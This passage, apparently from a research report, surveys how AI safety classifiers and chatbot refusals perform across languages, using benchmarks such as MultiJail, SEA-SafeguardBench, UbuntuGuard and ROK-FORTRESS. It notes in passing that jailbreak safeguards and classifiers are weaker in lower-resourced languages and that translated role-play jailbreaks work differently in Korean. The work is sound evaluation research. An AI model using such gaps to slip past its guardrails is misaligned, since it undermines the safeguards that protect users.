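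### How classifiers score on translated prompts

*The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models* (Vajjala, 2025) compared five classifiers on four datasets covering 18 languages. The classifiers were OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two sizes of IBM's Granite Guardian. Of the datasets, MultiJail and XSafety contain prompts translated into several languages, RTP-LX mixes translated prompts with adapted ones, and Aya Red-teaming contains prompts that people wrote separately in each language.

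All five classifiers caught more harmful prompts in some languages than in others. The Granite Guardian models did best overall, although all five classifiers appear to have had safety training only in English. Vajjala suggests that Granite Guardian's underlying language model is better at other languages. But the smaller Granite Guardian flagged a question about causing a train crash in English and passed it in Bengali, Swahili, Thai and Vietnamese. Vajjala ran compressed versions of the open models on a laptop, so the full versions may score differently.

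Three of the four datasets are supposed to contain only harmful prompts, so they can only measure the true positive rate (TPR). RTP-LX also contains harmless prompts, and both Granite Guardian models raised many false alarms on these. The gap between their accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts was larger in Swahili, Thai and Hindi than in better-resourced languages. A good score in Swahili on a harmful-only benchmark may therefore reflect a general tendency to flag Swahili text.

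Vajjala also found prompts labelled "harmful" that few people would object to, such as "Who are the people getting married?" and "Why did you hit me?" in MultiJail. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the wording of MultiJail's 315 English prompts, and it judged 45 of them benign or mostly harmless. A classifier that passed these 45 and flagged the other 270 would have a measured TPR of 0.86 without making a real mistake, while one that flagged everything would have a TPR of 1. The translations keep the faulty labels, which also distort comparisons between languages because a classifier looks safer in whichever language it flags more freely.

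Kumar and colleagues dealt with this problem by having GPT-4o relabel MultiJail and XSafety, so that their harmless prompts count as harmless. They tested 11 classifiers on these two benchmarks, RTP-LX and a machine-translated set of OpenAI moderation data. Each cell below gives F1 in percent, first for English and then for the multilingual version:

| Classifier | OpenAI moderation data | RTP-LX | MultiJail | XSafety |
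|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 74.4 / 69.5 | 91.3 / 83.2 | 93.9 / 86.4 | 72.1 / 35.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.7 / 74.0 | 48.5 / 44.9 | 79.9 / 78.1 | 60.8 / 25.7 |
| Google's moderation service | 59.6 / 53.9 | 90.4 / 83.2 | 83.1 / 80.9 | 50.4 / 41.8 |
| DuoGuard | 70.9 / 49.4 | 91.8 / 50.5 | 89.2 / 41.8 | 61.2 / 26.0 |
| MD-Judge | 79.9 / 61.5 | 85.3 / 38.6 | 91.2 / 38.5 | 69.0 / 17.2 |

All 11 classifiers scored lower on the multilingual version of all four benchmarks, so the assumption of equal error rates fails here. The size of the gap depends on the prompts as much as on the classifier. Llama Guard 3 lost less than two points on MultiJail but 35 on XSafety, although both consist of translated prompts, so even translated benchmarks don't give an operator a single estimate of how much worse it performs outside English. Ten of the 11 classifiers lost more than 20 points on XSafety.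 Its translations or labels may be partly responsible, but that wouldn't easily explain why Google's service lost only nine.

Classifier rankings also change between languages. MD-Judge beats Llama Guard 3 by 11 points on the English MultiJail prompts but trails it by 40 on the multilingual ones. MD-Judge's developers trained it on mostly English data.

Kumar and colleagues also tested prompts that mix several languages. F1 fell from 91.2 to 50.0 for MD-Judge and from 94.1 to 88.6 for PolyGuard-Qwen, while Llama Guard 3 stayed at about 80. On a different dataset, most classifiers did better on mixed text than on fully translated text, perhaps because some English words remained. Separate scores for each language would not predict either result.

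### Transfer to languages missing from the safety training

A developer can't collect safety data in every language and has to rely on some transfer. To measure how the number of training languages affects transfer, Joshi and colleagues trained versions of NVIDIA's classifier on 2, 4, 6, 9 and 12 languages and tested each version in 17. With English and Hindi alone, the average F1 on prompts from their own test set was 79.1. Adding Arabic and Japanese raised it to 84.3, although 13 of the 17 test languages were not in the training data. Training on 12 languages raised it only one more point, to 85.3.

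The nine-language version averaged 85.15 on its training languages and 84.95 on all 17. If every language counts equally, the eight untrained languages averaged about 84.7, roughly half a point below the trained ones. The classifier clearly transferred well to these eight, which are Italian, Korean, Dutch, Czech, Danish, Finnish, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese. But all eight have plenty of digital text, so the underlying Llama model had probably learned them well before its safety training. Multilingual safety data was still necessary, since an earlier NVIDIA classifier built on the same base and trained in English scored 63.9 on the nine languages.

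In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) tested a safety classifier of the same name on less-resourced languages. They started from XLM-R, a model trained on text in 100 languages, and grouped the languages into eight clusters by how similarly the model represented translated prompts. They trained the classifier on 13 languages, one or two from each cluster, and intended it for all 100. They then machine-translated six English benchmarks into 11 languages outside the training set, including Hausa, Pashto and Javanese. The larger version of CREST had an average F1 of 86.3 in English and between 82.6 (Icelandic) and 86.3 (Javanese) in the other 11 languages.

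These averages obscure weaker performance on some of the component benchmarks. HarmBench, StrongReject and RedTeam-2K contain only harmful prompts, and the average across the three was slightly higher in Hausa (89.2) than in English (88.7). The Aegis test set also contains harmless items, and F1 on it fell from 85.2 in English to 78.3 in Hausa. CREST may flag prompts more readily in Hausa, which would raise its scores on the harmful-only benchmarks and cause false alarms on Aegis. Confirming this would require the false positive rate in addition to Bansal and Mishra's F1 scores.

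Further experiments support the idea that training a classifier in one language improves its performance in related languages. A classifier trained only in Hindi averaged 86.3 on six languages of the Indian cluster, compared with 82.7 for one trained only in Chinese. On Sindhi, the Hindi-trained classifier scored slightly higher than one trained on Sindhi, 86.1 against 85.6. But both the training data and the test data were machine-translated, so the classifiers were tested only on the kind of text they had learned from.

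### When the policy changes language too

The operator's policy may also be in a language other than English. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Pakzad and Nissani tested this for Mozilla with questions that asylum seekers might ask a chatbot. They wrote 30 scenarios in English, had them translated into Farsi and checked by people, and gave all 60 versions to three chatbots. Three guardrails then judged every answer twice, once under an English policy and once under a Farsi policy with the same content.

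Here the judged text is identical and only the language of the policy differs, so translation errors in the scenarios can't explain a change in the score. Glider, a guardrail that scores answers from 0 to 4, gave scores that differed by at least two points for 22, 32 and 24 of the 60 answers from each of the three chatbots, respectively. A guardrail based on GPT-5-nano, which gives a pass or a fail, reversed its verdict on 10 to 21% of answers. FlowJudge's scores almost never moved by two points, but it scored nearly every answer high, so it may be stable only because it is lenient. Pakzad and Nissani averaged three runs for GPT-5-nano but ran the other two guardrails only once, so part of Glider's inconsistency may be random.

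The comparison between English and Farsi answers is harder to interpret because only the questions were translated. The chatbots wrote new answers in each language, and these may differ in quality. A bilingual researcher rated Mistral Small's answers 4.10 out of 5 on average in English and 3.55 in Farsi. The FlowJudge guardrail, using the English policy, rated them 4.20 in English and 4.65 in Farsi. If the researcher's ratings were right, the guardrail scored the worse answers higher.

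Mozilla's results suggest that translating the policy, even faithfully, can change how the classifier produces its output, as rewriting the policy does. A selection diagram would show this change as an S node pointing to the output. Glider's scores were closer to the researcher's under the English policy in five of six comparisons, which is a reason to keep the policy in English until someone has tested the translated one.

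### Chatbots that refuse, and why they differ from classifiers

Much of this testing concerns chatbots' own refusals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, summarizes a joint test that Singapore's AI Safety Institute led with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and tested safeguards in five harm categories. Safeguards against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) were the weakest, especially outside English. Automatic grading also differed from the human experts' grading in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. A per-language failure rate based on automatic grades alone may therefore be wrong by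 a different amount in each language.

The Forum adds that it is still unclear whether safety is weaker outside English because of the chatbot, the classifiers around it or both. It recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. A classifier's error rate can't be inferred from a chatbot's refusals, because the two are trained differently and make different kinds of decisions.

In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) translated harmless but sensitive-looking prompts into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. For each of four chat models, they made a second version without the internal mechanism that triggers refusals, and a judge model compared the helpfulness of the two versions' answers. Both versions share any general weakness in a language such as Thai, so the difference between them isolates the helpfulness lost to safety training. For most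 models and languages, this loss was larger than in English, and often the safety training also prevented fewer harmful answers. In Chinese, safety training gave nearly the same protection as in English, but most models still lost more helpfulness. Where the Qwen3 model lost little helpfulness outside English, it was because its safety training hardly took effect there.

If a classifier behaved like the worst of these cases, its TPR would be lower and its FPR higher than in English, and changing the threshold could not restore both rates.

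### A separate language gap for every prompt

Zhang and colleagues also measured refusals by chat models rather than verdicts by classifiers, but their method breaks a language gap down by prompt and would work for classifier verdicts too. It comes from item response theory, which test designers use to separate a student's ability from a question's difficulty. Here the students are 61 configurations of 16 chat models, with up to four settings per model for the randomness of its replies. Each configuration answered MultiJail's 315 prompts ten times in each of ten languages, producing 1.9 million replies in total, which GPT-5.2 graded as safe or unsafe. Two of the researchers regraded 300 replies and agreed with 93% and 97% of GPT-5.2's verdicts.

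The model gives the chance that chatbot j replies safely to prompt i in language L:

P(safe) = σ(α_i × [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)]), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

- θ_j is the chatbot's ability, meaning its general robustness, and δ_jL is the change in that ability in language L.
- β_i is the prompt's difficulty in English.
- γ_L is the language effect, the extra difficulty that language L adds to every prompt.
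- τ_iL is the item-specific gap, the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. This is the model's measure of differential item functioning.
- α_i is the prompt's discrimination, or how sharply it separates robust chatbots from weak ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero. For a prompt with discrimination 1 and difficulty 0.5, and a chatbot with ability 2 in both languages, the chance of a safe reply in English is σ(2 − 0.5) = σ(1.5) = 0.82. In the other language, a language effect of 0.3 lowers it to σ(1.2) = 0.77, and an item-specific gap of 1 lowers it further to σ(0.2) = 0.55. Discrimination multiplies the value inside σ, so at 2.72, the average in the study, the three chances would be 0.98, 0.96 and 0.63.

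The replies alone do not determine how much of a difference comes from the language and how much from the prompts, because adding 0.2 to a language effect and subtracting 0.2 from every item-specific gap in that language leaves the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 anchor items, prompts that they treat as having almost no item-specific gap in any language. To find them, they set aside prompts that almost always or almost never received safe replies, compared each remaining prompt's results in English with its results in the other languages, and took the 40 with the smallest differences. For the other prompts, they assume that most gaps are near zero but allow for a few large ones.

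The method assumes that the prompts chosen as anchors have no gap between languages, and the researchers tested this assumption in simulations. When half of the prompts had gaps, equally often in each direction, only 4% of the chosen anchors had one. When every gap made its prompt harder, 60% did, which is worse than choosing at random. With a mixture of gaps like the one in the real data, the figure was 27%. If most prompts become harder in Javanese by varying amounts, the method may therefore attribute part of this to the language as a whole.

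Surprisingly, English was the least safe language for 22 of the study's 61 configurations: all 16 of Grok's, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five. Grok gave unsafe replies to 22% of English prompts and 12% of Bengali ones, and fewer than 1% of its Bengali replies showed that it had not understood the language. Most models appear four times, so the configurations are not independent, but the share was similar with one configuration per model (six of 16).

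This reversal does not necessarily occur in classifiers. When a chatbot doesn't understand a harmful prompt, it usually gives no useful answer, and a grader may count that as safe. A classifier that doesn't understand the prompt must still label it, and if the label is "safe", the prompt gets through. Kumar and colleagues found that all 11 classifiers were weaker outside English, which is consistent with this difference.

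Translation quality explains only about 1% of the variance in the item-specific gaps, though it matters more in extreme cases. In the languages that native speakers checked, six of the 50 largest gaps involved severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. The native speakers also examined 30 prompts with large gaps and perfect translations, and in 12 they found a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to the FBI or to US Social Security numbers. The other 18 gaps remain unexplained, and only one speaker per language made these judgments.

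Language and harm category together explain only 8% of the variance in the item-specific gaps, which matters to an operator who hopes to reweight English results by harm type. Noise is not the main reason, because estimates from two halves of the data correlated at 0.90. Two prompts about the same kind of harm, in the same language, can therefore have very different gaps. Large gaps are concentrated in the theft category partly because of a single prompt, a question about stealing a car that the Bengali version turned into one about warming it up. That prompt accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps, each in a different language.

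Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the model could predict whether replies were safe in a language it had not seen. They fitted it to nine languages and tested it on the tenth. The model reached an AUC of 0.875, meaning that a randomly chosen safe reply had an 87.5% chance of receiving a higher predicted probability of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. The AUC of predictions based on each language's past safety rates fell to 0.5, no better than guessing, because a new language has no past rates.

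That comparison overstates the success. Each chatbot's overall safety rate alone gave an AUC of 0.701. A version of the model without item-specific gaps also reached 0.875, since nobody can know the gaps for a language before collecting data in it. The researchers did not test the most natural baseline, each prompt's average safety rate in the other nine languages. The result does support the claim that rankings carry over, because prompts that are hard in nine languages tend to be hard in the tenth, and robust chatbots tend to stay robust. But it doesn't show that the predicted safety rates are accurate, because AUC depends only on the order of the predictions and would be just as high if every reply in the new language were much less likely to be safe than predicted.

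### Topics, wording and judgments that never occur in English

A translated benchmark keeps the English mix of prompts, so its average true positive rate in Hausa weights each kind of request by how often it appears in the English benchmark. The benchmark can measure the rate separately for each kind of request that occurs in English, but it has no data on kinds that occur only in Hausa.

Some of the English content also makes little sense elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues found that about a quarter of the prompts in NVIDIA's English data referred to a particular culture. One concerned a fake Social Security card, which few people in India would have reason to request. The researchers had a language model adapt such prompts before translation, for example by replacing the card with an Aadhaar card, the Indian identity document. Training on the adapted prompts raised the average F1 from 81.7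 to 82.8. But after adaptation, the content differs between languages along with the wording, which removes part of the control that made the parallel design useful. Because adaptation always starts from an English prompt, it also can't produce prompts about harms that have no English counterpart.

Real conversations have a different mix of topics from translated datasets. The most common harms in the chatbot logs that Kumar and colleagues added to their training data were sex crimes and sexual content, while the most common in the English dataset they translated were non-violent crimes and hate. A classifier trained only on the logs had an F1 of 64.7 on the translated test set, compared with 85.0 for one trained only on translations. On a collection of other safety and toxicity datasets, the log-trained classifier detected slightly more of the harmful items, 82.3% against 79.8%. A high score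 on translated prompts may therefore partly reflect training on translated prompts.

The Frontier Model Forum warns of "translationese", the unnatural wording typical of translations. Classifiers tested on translations might therefore do worse on prompts that people wrote in their own language. Consistent with this, CREST's larger version scored only 56.8 on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a benchmark of culturally specific harms. But in Vajjala's results, the best classifiers had their highest average on Aya Red-teaming, the only dataset without translated prompts. A translated benchmark can therefore overstate or understate how well a classifier handles prompts originally written in a language, and an operator can't correct for this by lowering scores by a fixed amount.

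Copying labels across languages also prevents a benchmark from recording disagreement between communities. If English-speaking annotators considered a prompt harmless but Hausa speakers would find it dangerous, the benchmark still marks a classifier correct for passing the prompt in Hausa.

A classifier's TPR on translated prompts can still put bounds on its TPR in the target community. Suppose the TPR on translated prompts is 0.85, and 30% of the harmful prompts in the Hausa-speaking community are of kinds that the English benchmark lacks. If the 0.85 holds for the other 70%, the classifier catches at least 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 of all harmful prompts and at most 0.595 + 0.3 = 0.895. To narrow that range, the operator needs Hausa speakers to supply prompts of the missing kinds.

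## Benchmarks written or adapted by native speakers

Native speakers can adapt an existing prompt or write a new one. If a Hausa speaker rewords a translated prompt the way people in Kano would ask it, the result is a manifestation shift, and the reworded prompt can still be compared with the English original. A speaker who writes a new prompt can also introduce a topic that has no English counterpart, such as a local taboo, in which case overlap fails.

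A classifier may score lower on native-written prompts because of their language, wording or topic. Where local people also assign the labels, it may score lower because they have a different idea of what is harmful. Most benchmarks change several of these factors at once.

### Three sets of prompts from Southeast Asia

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, cover eight languages: English, Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. The public benchmark has 21,640 items, of which 13,830 are prompts and 7,810 are responses, in three subsets:

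- General. The researchers took 600 prompts with responses from three English benchmarks and ran them through Google's translation system. Native speakers then edited every translation to sound natural, and could make it ruder where the context called for it.
- In the wild. Native speakers proposed 1,338 local topics, such as festivals, foods and public figures. They wrote safe and harmful prompts about the same subjects, in both English and their own language.
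- Content generation. The researchers listed things that people should not do in each country and used templates to turn them into requests, for example for a blog post that encourages the behaviour. GPT-4o wrote the responses in English, and translators produced the regional versions. Four annotators labelled each item as safe, sensitive or harmful.

Tasawong and colleagues say they tested 20 models, although their main results table lists 24 systems. Nine of these are general-purpose language models instructed to act as classifiers. The main measure is average precision, on a scale of 0 to 100. For prompts, the mean score was lower in the regional languages than in English by 5.7 points on the general subset, 6.1 on the in-the-wild subset and 5.4 on the content generation subset. Scores were lowest in Tamil and Burmese.

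The differences between subsets were much larger. In English, Llama Guard 3 8B scored 93.9 on general prompts and 56.7 on content-generation prompts. The mean drop between these subsets was 36.4 points. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that current classifiers do not account for the region's taboos.

Local references alone did not cause the drop. On the in-the-wild prompts, Llama Guard 3 8B scored 97.3 in English and 95.7 in the regional languages, higher than on the general subset. It did so even though nearly half of the distinct words in the English versions of these prompts do not occur in the general subset. But the writers knew whether each prompt had to be safe or harmful, and people asked for a harmful prompt probably write an obvious one. The test would then have few borderline cases, as with the hospital patients in the medical example.

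A classifier with high average precision can also miss many of these prompts in practice. For English prompts about Thailand, Llama Guard 3 8B had an average precision of 93.0 but an F1 of only 48.7 at the usual threshold of 0.5. Given its false-positive rate of 0.5%, that F1 implies that it flagged about a third of the harmful prompts. Its scores ranked the prompts well, but the threshold was far too high. In a separate threshold analysis, Tasawong and colleagues found that the F1 of both this classifier and ShieldGemma 9B peaked at a threshold of around 0.1.

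### A ranking that reverses on the same prompts

The general subset has the same content and labels in every language, so it directly tests whether rankings carry over. Llama Guard 4 beats Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose model from Google, by 92.6 to 89.3 in English, but loses by 84.6 to 87.5 on average across the seven regional languages. An operator who chose between them on English results would pick the one that does worse in the region.

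The average hides a further split (average precision on general prompts):

| Language | Llama Guard 4 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 92.6 | 89.3 |
| Vietnamese | 91.0 | 89.3 |
| Indonesian | 89.7 | 88.0 |
| Thai | 89.5 | 88.5 |
| Malay | 86.3 | 87.4 |
| Tagalog | 84.0 | 88.2 |
| Tamil | 76.2 | 86.6 |
| Burmese | 75.4 | 84.6 |

The English ranking holds in Vietnamese, Indonesian and Thai. It reverses in the other four languages, and only Tamil and Burmese have gaps of more than five points. The results therefore support opposite choices for buyers who need a classifier for Vietnamese and those who need one for Burmese.

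Average precision is not enough to choose a classifier in Yangon either, because at the default threshold Gemma flagged 71% of the harmless Burmese prompts and Llama Guard 4 flagged 36%. Llama Guard 4's false-positive rate rose from 9% in English to 36% in Burmese but fell in Meta's multilingual tests, so the direction of the change depends on the languages or the test items. Lowering the threshold might help in the languages Meta tested, but it would cause more false alarms in Burmese.

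### Whether culture lowers scores more than language

Tasawong and colleagues observed a mean drop of 36 points between subsets and a drop of five or six between languages. This doesn't by itself show that culture matters far more than language, because average precision depends on the base rate, which differs between the subsets. Harmful prompts make up 349 of every 600 in the general subset (58%), half of the in-the-wild subset and 670 of 3,010 in the content-generation subset (22%). A random ranking would therefore also lose 36 points between the general and content-generation subsets.

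The change in base rate lowers a good classifier's score less than a random one's. If Llama Guard 3 8B separated harmful from harmless prompts equally well in both subsets, so that only the base rate changed, the odds that a flagged prompt is harmful would change by the same factor at every threshold. The score would fall most if precision started out equal at every threshold, so that case gives an upper limit on the loss. Tasawong and colleagues averaged scores over seven countries, where the share of harmful prompts ranges from 4% for Myanmar to 40% for the Philippines. With these shares, the change in base rate could lower the English score from 93.9 to no lower than about 70. The actual score was 56.7, so the base rate can explain at most 23 of the 37 points lost, and other differences must explain at least 14.

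One such difference is the "sensitive" label, which covers 1,576 of the content-generation prompts, or 52%. Annotators used it for prompts that might offend some people without harming anyone, and items without a clear majority also received it. Because the classifiers have only two labels, Tasawong and colleagues counted sensitive prompts as safe. A classifier that flags a request for an article promoting a taboo behaviour is therefore marked wrong if the request has the sensitive label. Gemma 3 27B flagged 44% of the English prompts counted as safe in this subset, but only 19% after the researchers removed the sensitive ones.

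The appendix repeats the analysis without sensitive prompts for 22 of the systems. The mean drop in English from the general subset to content generation shrinks from 36 points to 7, while the gap between English and the regional languages grows from 5 points to 9. Llama Guard 3 8B scores 89.9 in English and 78.4 in the regional languages. It still drops four points in English from the general subset to content generation, but the remaining difference in base rates could explain all of that drop. So for requests that local annotators considered clearly safe or clearly harmful, the language mattered at least as much as the cultural content.

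Tasawong and colleagues regard this version as less important because handling sensitive cases is the main difficulty of cultural safety. Removing those cases does make the test easier. Their results for responses also support an effect of culture beyond that of the base rate. They counted sensitive responses as harmful, so 39% of the content-generation responses were harmful, close to the 42% in the general subset, but the mean score in English still fell by 21 points.

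Most of these "harmful" responses, 984 of 1,156, are sensitive ones, and it is debatable whether a classifier should flag them. The annotators had an extra rule that text must be appropriate to the country's traditions and regulations. The general-purpose models received a list of fourteen standard harm categories without this rule. Part of the drop is therefore an annotation shift, since the models and annotators applied different policies.

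Adding the country's name and an instruction to consider its culture helped one of three models. SEA-LION, a version of Gemma trained on Southeast Asian text, gained 3.5 points on English content-generation prompts and 7.3 on regional ones. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o became slightly worse on both. Tasawong and colleagues infer that a model can use such an instruction only if it already has knowledge of the culture. Examples from Myanmar illustrate the knowledge required. Annotators judged that a request for a newsletter telling people they may touch Buddhist monks without permission was safe, but that a request for a blog post saying it is acceptable to criticize Buddhism was harmful. Llama Guard 3 8B misclassified both. However, only eight of the English prompts about Myanmar are harmful, so the country's very low score of 10.9 is unreliable.

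### African topics under a written policy

If classifiers fail because they lack the local rules, supplying the rules should help. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *UbuntuGuard* with conversations on African topics in ten African languages and English. They started from questions that 155 physicians, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries had written to provoke harmful answers. For each question, GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules suited to the country and subject. Two other language models then wrote one conversation in which a chatbot follows the rules and one in which it breaks them.

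The experts' knowledge thus determined the topics, but language models wrote the policies and the conversations, and Google Translate produced the African-language versions. The researchers compared three conditions: policy and conversation both in English, an African-language conversation with an English policy, and both in the African language. They call the last one full localization, although the topics are African in all three. Seven of their fifteen models show the range (F1 in percent):

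| Model | All English | African-language conversation, English policy | All in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |

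All seven general-purpose models in the study, including Llama 3.3 70B, scored between 94 and 99 in English, so African subject matter evidently gave little trouble to a capable model given the rules. Llama Guard 3, which applies fixed harm categories, scored only 50 on the same English conversations because its policy differs from the one used to label them. Improving its Hausa or Yoruba would not remove that mismatch.

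The two GPT-OSS-Safeguard models scored 12 to 14 points lower when the language of the conversation changed. Translating the policy as well had less predictable effects. The larger GPT-OSS-Safeguard lost another 30 points, while DynaGuard, a classifier designed to follow custom policies, gained almost eight and overtook CultureGuard. These results, like Mozilla's experiment with Farsi policies, are a reason to test a translated policy before using it.

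The conversations may be easier than real ones, since the models that wrote them were instructed to follow or break specific rules. Abdullahi and colleagues dropped any pair whose policy or conversation scored too low on an automatic translation check, which left all 435 test pairs in Swahili but only 98 of 388 in Igbo. The English test set did not go through this filter, so its items do not exactly match those in the African-language sets. Native speakers reviewed 20 pairs in each of four languages to set the cut-off, and the researchers applied it to the other languages without native-speaker review.

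### Classifiers trained on local data in Singapore and India

*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes RabakBench, a benchmark of 1,341 texts in Singlish, a Singaporean variety of English that mixes in Malay, Tamil and the Chinese language Hokkien. The texts are comments from local web forums, comments rephrased as chatbot requests, and prompts that language models generated to fool existing classifiers. GPT-4o mini translated the whole set into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, using examples that language professionals had checked.

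The same team at Singapore's government technology agency built a classifier for this setting, LionGuard 2. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) report in *LIONGUARD 2* that it achieved an F1 of 88.1 on Singlish, while six commercial and open classifiers scored between 55.2 and 69.6. In Tamil, however, it scored 66.6, below Llama Guard 4 (73.0) and Google's Model Armor (73.4).

The Singlish result is less impressive than it looks, because 76.6% of the benchmark's texts are harmful. A classifier that flagged every text would have an F1 of about 87, almost as high as LionGuard 2's and far above those of the other six. The builders also searched for prompts that five classifiers got wrong, and these make up 22% of the set. OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard 3 were among the five, which puts them at a disadvantage. Llama Guard 4 was not among them and still scored only 60.6.

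LionGuard 2 also has an advantage because its training data resembles the benchmark. Both include comments from Singaporean forums, use the same harm categories, and take their labels from majority votes of the same three language models. These models agreed well with a panel of six people on 50 examples (mean kappa 0.70), but any systematic mistakes they make would appear in both the training data and the test. With the same architecture, training on local comments gave an average F1 of 80.3, while training on public English datasets gave 45.3. Local data evidently helped, but the gap reflects both knowledge of Singlish and practice with this labelling scheme.

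SEA-SafeguardBench offers an independent check because other writers wrote its Singaporean prompts. On the in-the-wild prompts about Singapore, Tasawong and colleagues measured an average precision of 96.7 for LionGuard 2 in English and 56.7 in Tamil, where a random ranking would score 50. The topics are the same in both languages, so the lower score in Tamil was due to the language. LionGuard 2's training set contained no Tamil except the Tamil words in Singlish texts. Tan and colleagues had tried adding machine-translated Tamil, but it lowered the scores, possibly because the translations lost some of the toxicity.

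In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on ten Indian languages and English. Native speakers did not write the data, which the researchers describe as culturally grounded. Google Translate produced the ten Indian-language versions from an existing NVIDIA dataset, and the prompts about religion, caste and regional customs came from that dataset's Hindi portion. On user prompts, the classifier's F1 was 89.1 in English and averaged 87.9 across the ten Indian languages.

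Culturally specific prompts were slightly harder to classify than generic ones, with a mean F1 of 85.2 against 86.7. The gap was larger on responses, at 82.5 against 86.9. In languages absent from the training data, F1 on all prompts ranged from 83.9 in Nepali to 75.3 in Konkani. Within this benchmark, moving to an untrained language lowered F1 more than moving to a cultural topic. The test prompts went through the same translation system as the training prompts, so these scores don't show how the classifier handles what people in India actually type.

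Bramhecha and colleagues also report that the classifier raised no false alarms on XSTest, an English benchmark that contrasts harmless prompts that sound dangerous with harmful ones. However, their percentages for accuracy, refusals and correctly rejected prompts are consistent with only one of the 450 prompts having been counted as safe. If so, the zero false-positive rate rests on a single prompt and is almost no evidence that the classifier avoids false alarms.

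### Varying the language and the setting separately

Unlike the benchmarks discussed so far, *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) changes the cultural setting between Korean and American while keeping everything else fixed. The study, by Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, tests chat models' replies, but the same prompts would also work for classifiers.

The benchmark contains 1,235 tasks on weapons, political violence, crime and leaks of sensitive information. Of these, 565 have no local references and exist in an English and a Korean version. The other 670 exist in four versions, one for each combination of language and setting (American or Korean). To change the setting, native Korean speakers replaced institutions, people and places with local equivalents, for example the American test site at Groom Lake with the Korean one at Anheung. The harmful request stayed the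 same. Each prompt also has a harmless counterpart with similar keywords, to measure unnecessary refusals.

Judge models check each reply against a list of specific harmful details, with weights from 1 to 3 for severity. A refusal scores 0 and a reply with every detail on the list scores 100. If H is the mean score, the four versions show whether the effect of language depends on the setting:

interaction = [H(Korean, Korea) − H(English, Korea)] − [H(Korean, US) − H(English, US)].

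Suppose a model's harmfulness score is 40 on English prompts with an American setting and 30 on their Korean translations. On this translated benchmark, Korean lowers harmfulness by 10 points. If the model scores 42 in English and 38 in Korean on prompts with a Korean setting, the reduction there is only 4 points, and the interaction between language and setting is 6 points. The 10-point reduction would carry over to the prompts Koreans would write about their own country only if the interaction were zero.

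Models consistently gave less harmful replies to the Korean versions, although Lee and colleagues had expected local settings to get past safety training centred on the West. The effect of the setting varied between models. In some, a Korean setting offset part of the reduction in harmfulness that came from the language.

Part of the reduction was due to the form of the prompts. Most requests came inside a jailbreak, such as a role-play. When the researchers removed the jailbreaks and asked directly, closed-source models still gave slightly less harmful replies in Korean, but open-source models gave more harmful ones. A jailbreak written for English may work less well in Korean, so an evaluation made up of translated jailbreaks could make models look safer in Korean than they are when people ask directly.

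Lee and colleagues cite two other Korean benchmarks with the opposite result. In CAGE, prompts adapted to Korea succeeded more often than direct translations, and KSAFE-MM found a similar effect for prompts with images. A language model generated the prompts in CAGE, and KSAFE-MM includes new requests about Korean history and society, whereas ROK-FORTRESS substitutes names within a fixed request. "Localisation" therefore covers several kinds of change, and a result for one may not hold for another.

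### Literal and localised wording

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) translated an English set of harmful questions into Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi, a language of Ghana, and native speakers corrected the translations. The same speakers then reworded each literal translation the way people in their community would naturally express it, keeping the harmful request the same. The resulting dataset is called LoDNA. As in ROK-FORTRESS, the researchers tested chat models, here with seven or eight billion parameters.

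Instead of grading replies, Oppong and colleagues examined the models' internal activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes while processing a prompt. They averaged the activations for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for safe ones. The difference, r_en, serves as the English refusal signal. They calculated the same difference, r_t, for each target language, once with literal and once with localised harmful prompts. The share of the English signal that remains is

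retained share = 100 × (r_en · r_t) / (r_en · r_en),

where the dot stands for the dot product of two lists of numbers. The share is 100% if the target language reproduces the English difference, zero if the two are unrelated, and negative if they point in opposing directions.

The researchers give these shares for three models in four languages. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the share was below 10% for both kinds of prompt, and it was often negative. The exception was Llama in Swahili, where the share was 27.3% for literal prompts and 27.7% for localised ones. The shares for the two kinds of prompt never differed by more than 3.2 percentage points. The models' probability of beginning a standard refusal was also about the same, at 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localised ones.

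On this evidence, translation into these languages already causes the problem, and local wording adds little to it. But the measure averages over many prompts, which can hide individual ones that localisation made much harder or easier. The literal and localised signals also share a baseline of safe prompts, which makes them more alike. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that models of this size have had no explicit safety training in African languages, and that splitting words into fragments, especially in Amharic, may distort the activations. Standard refusal phrases are a poor guide when a model often repeats itself or switches language.

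### Why LoDNA points to language and SEA-SafeguardBench to culture

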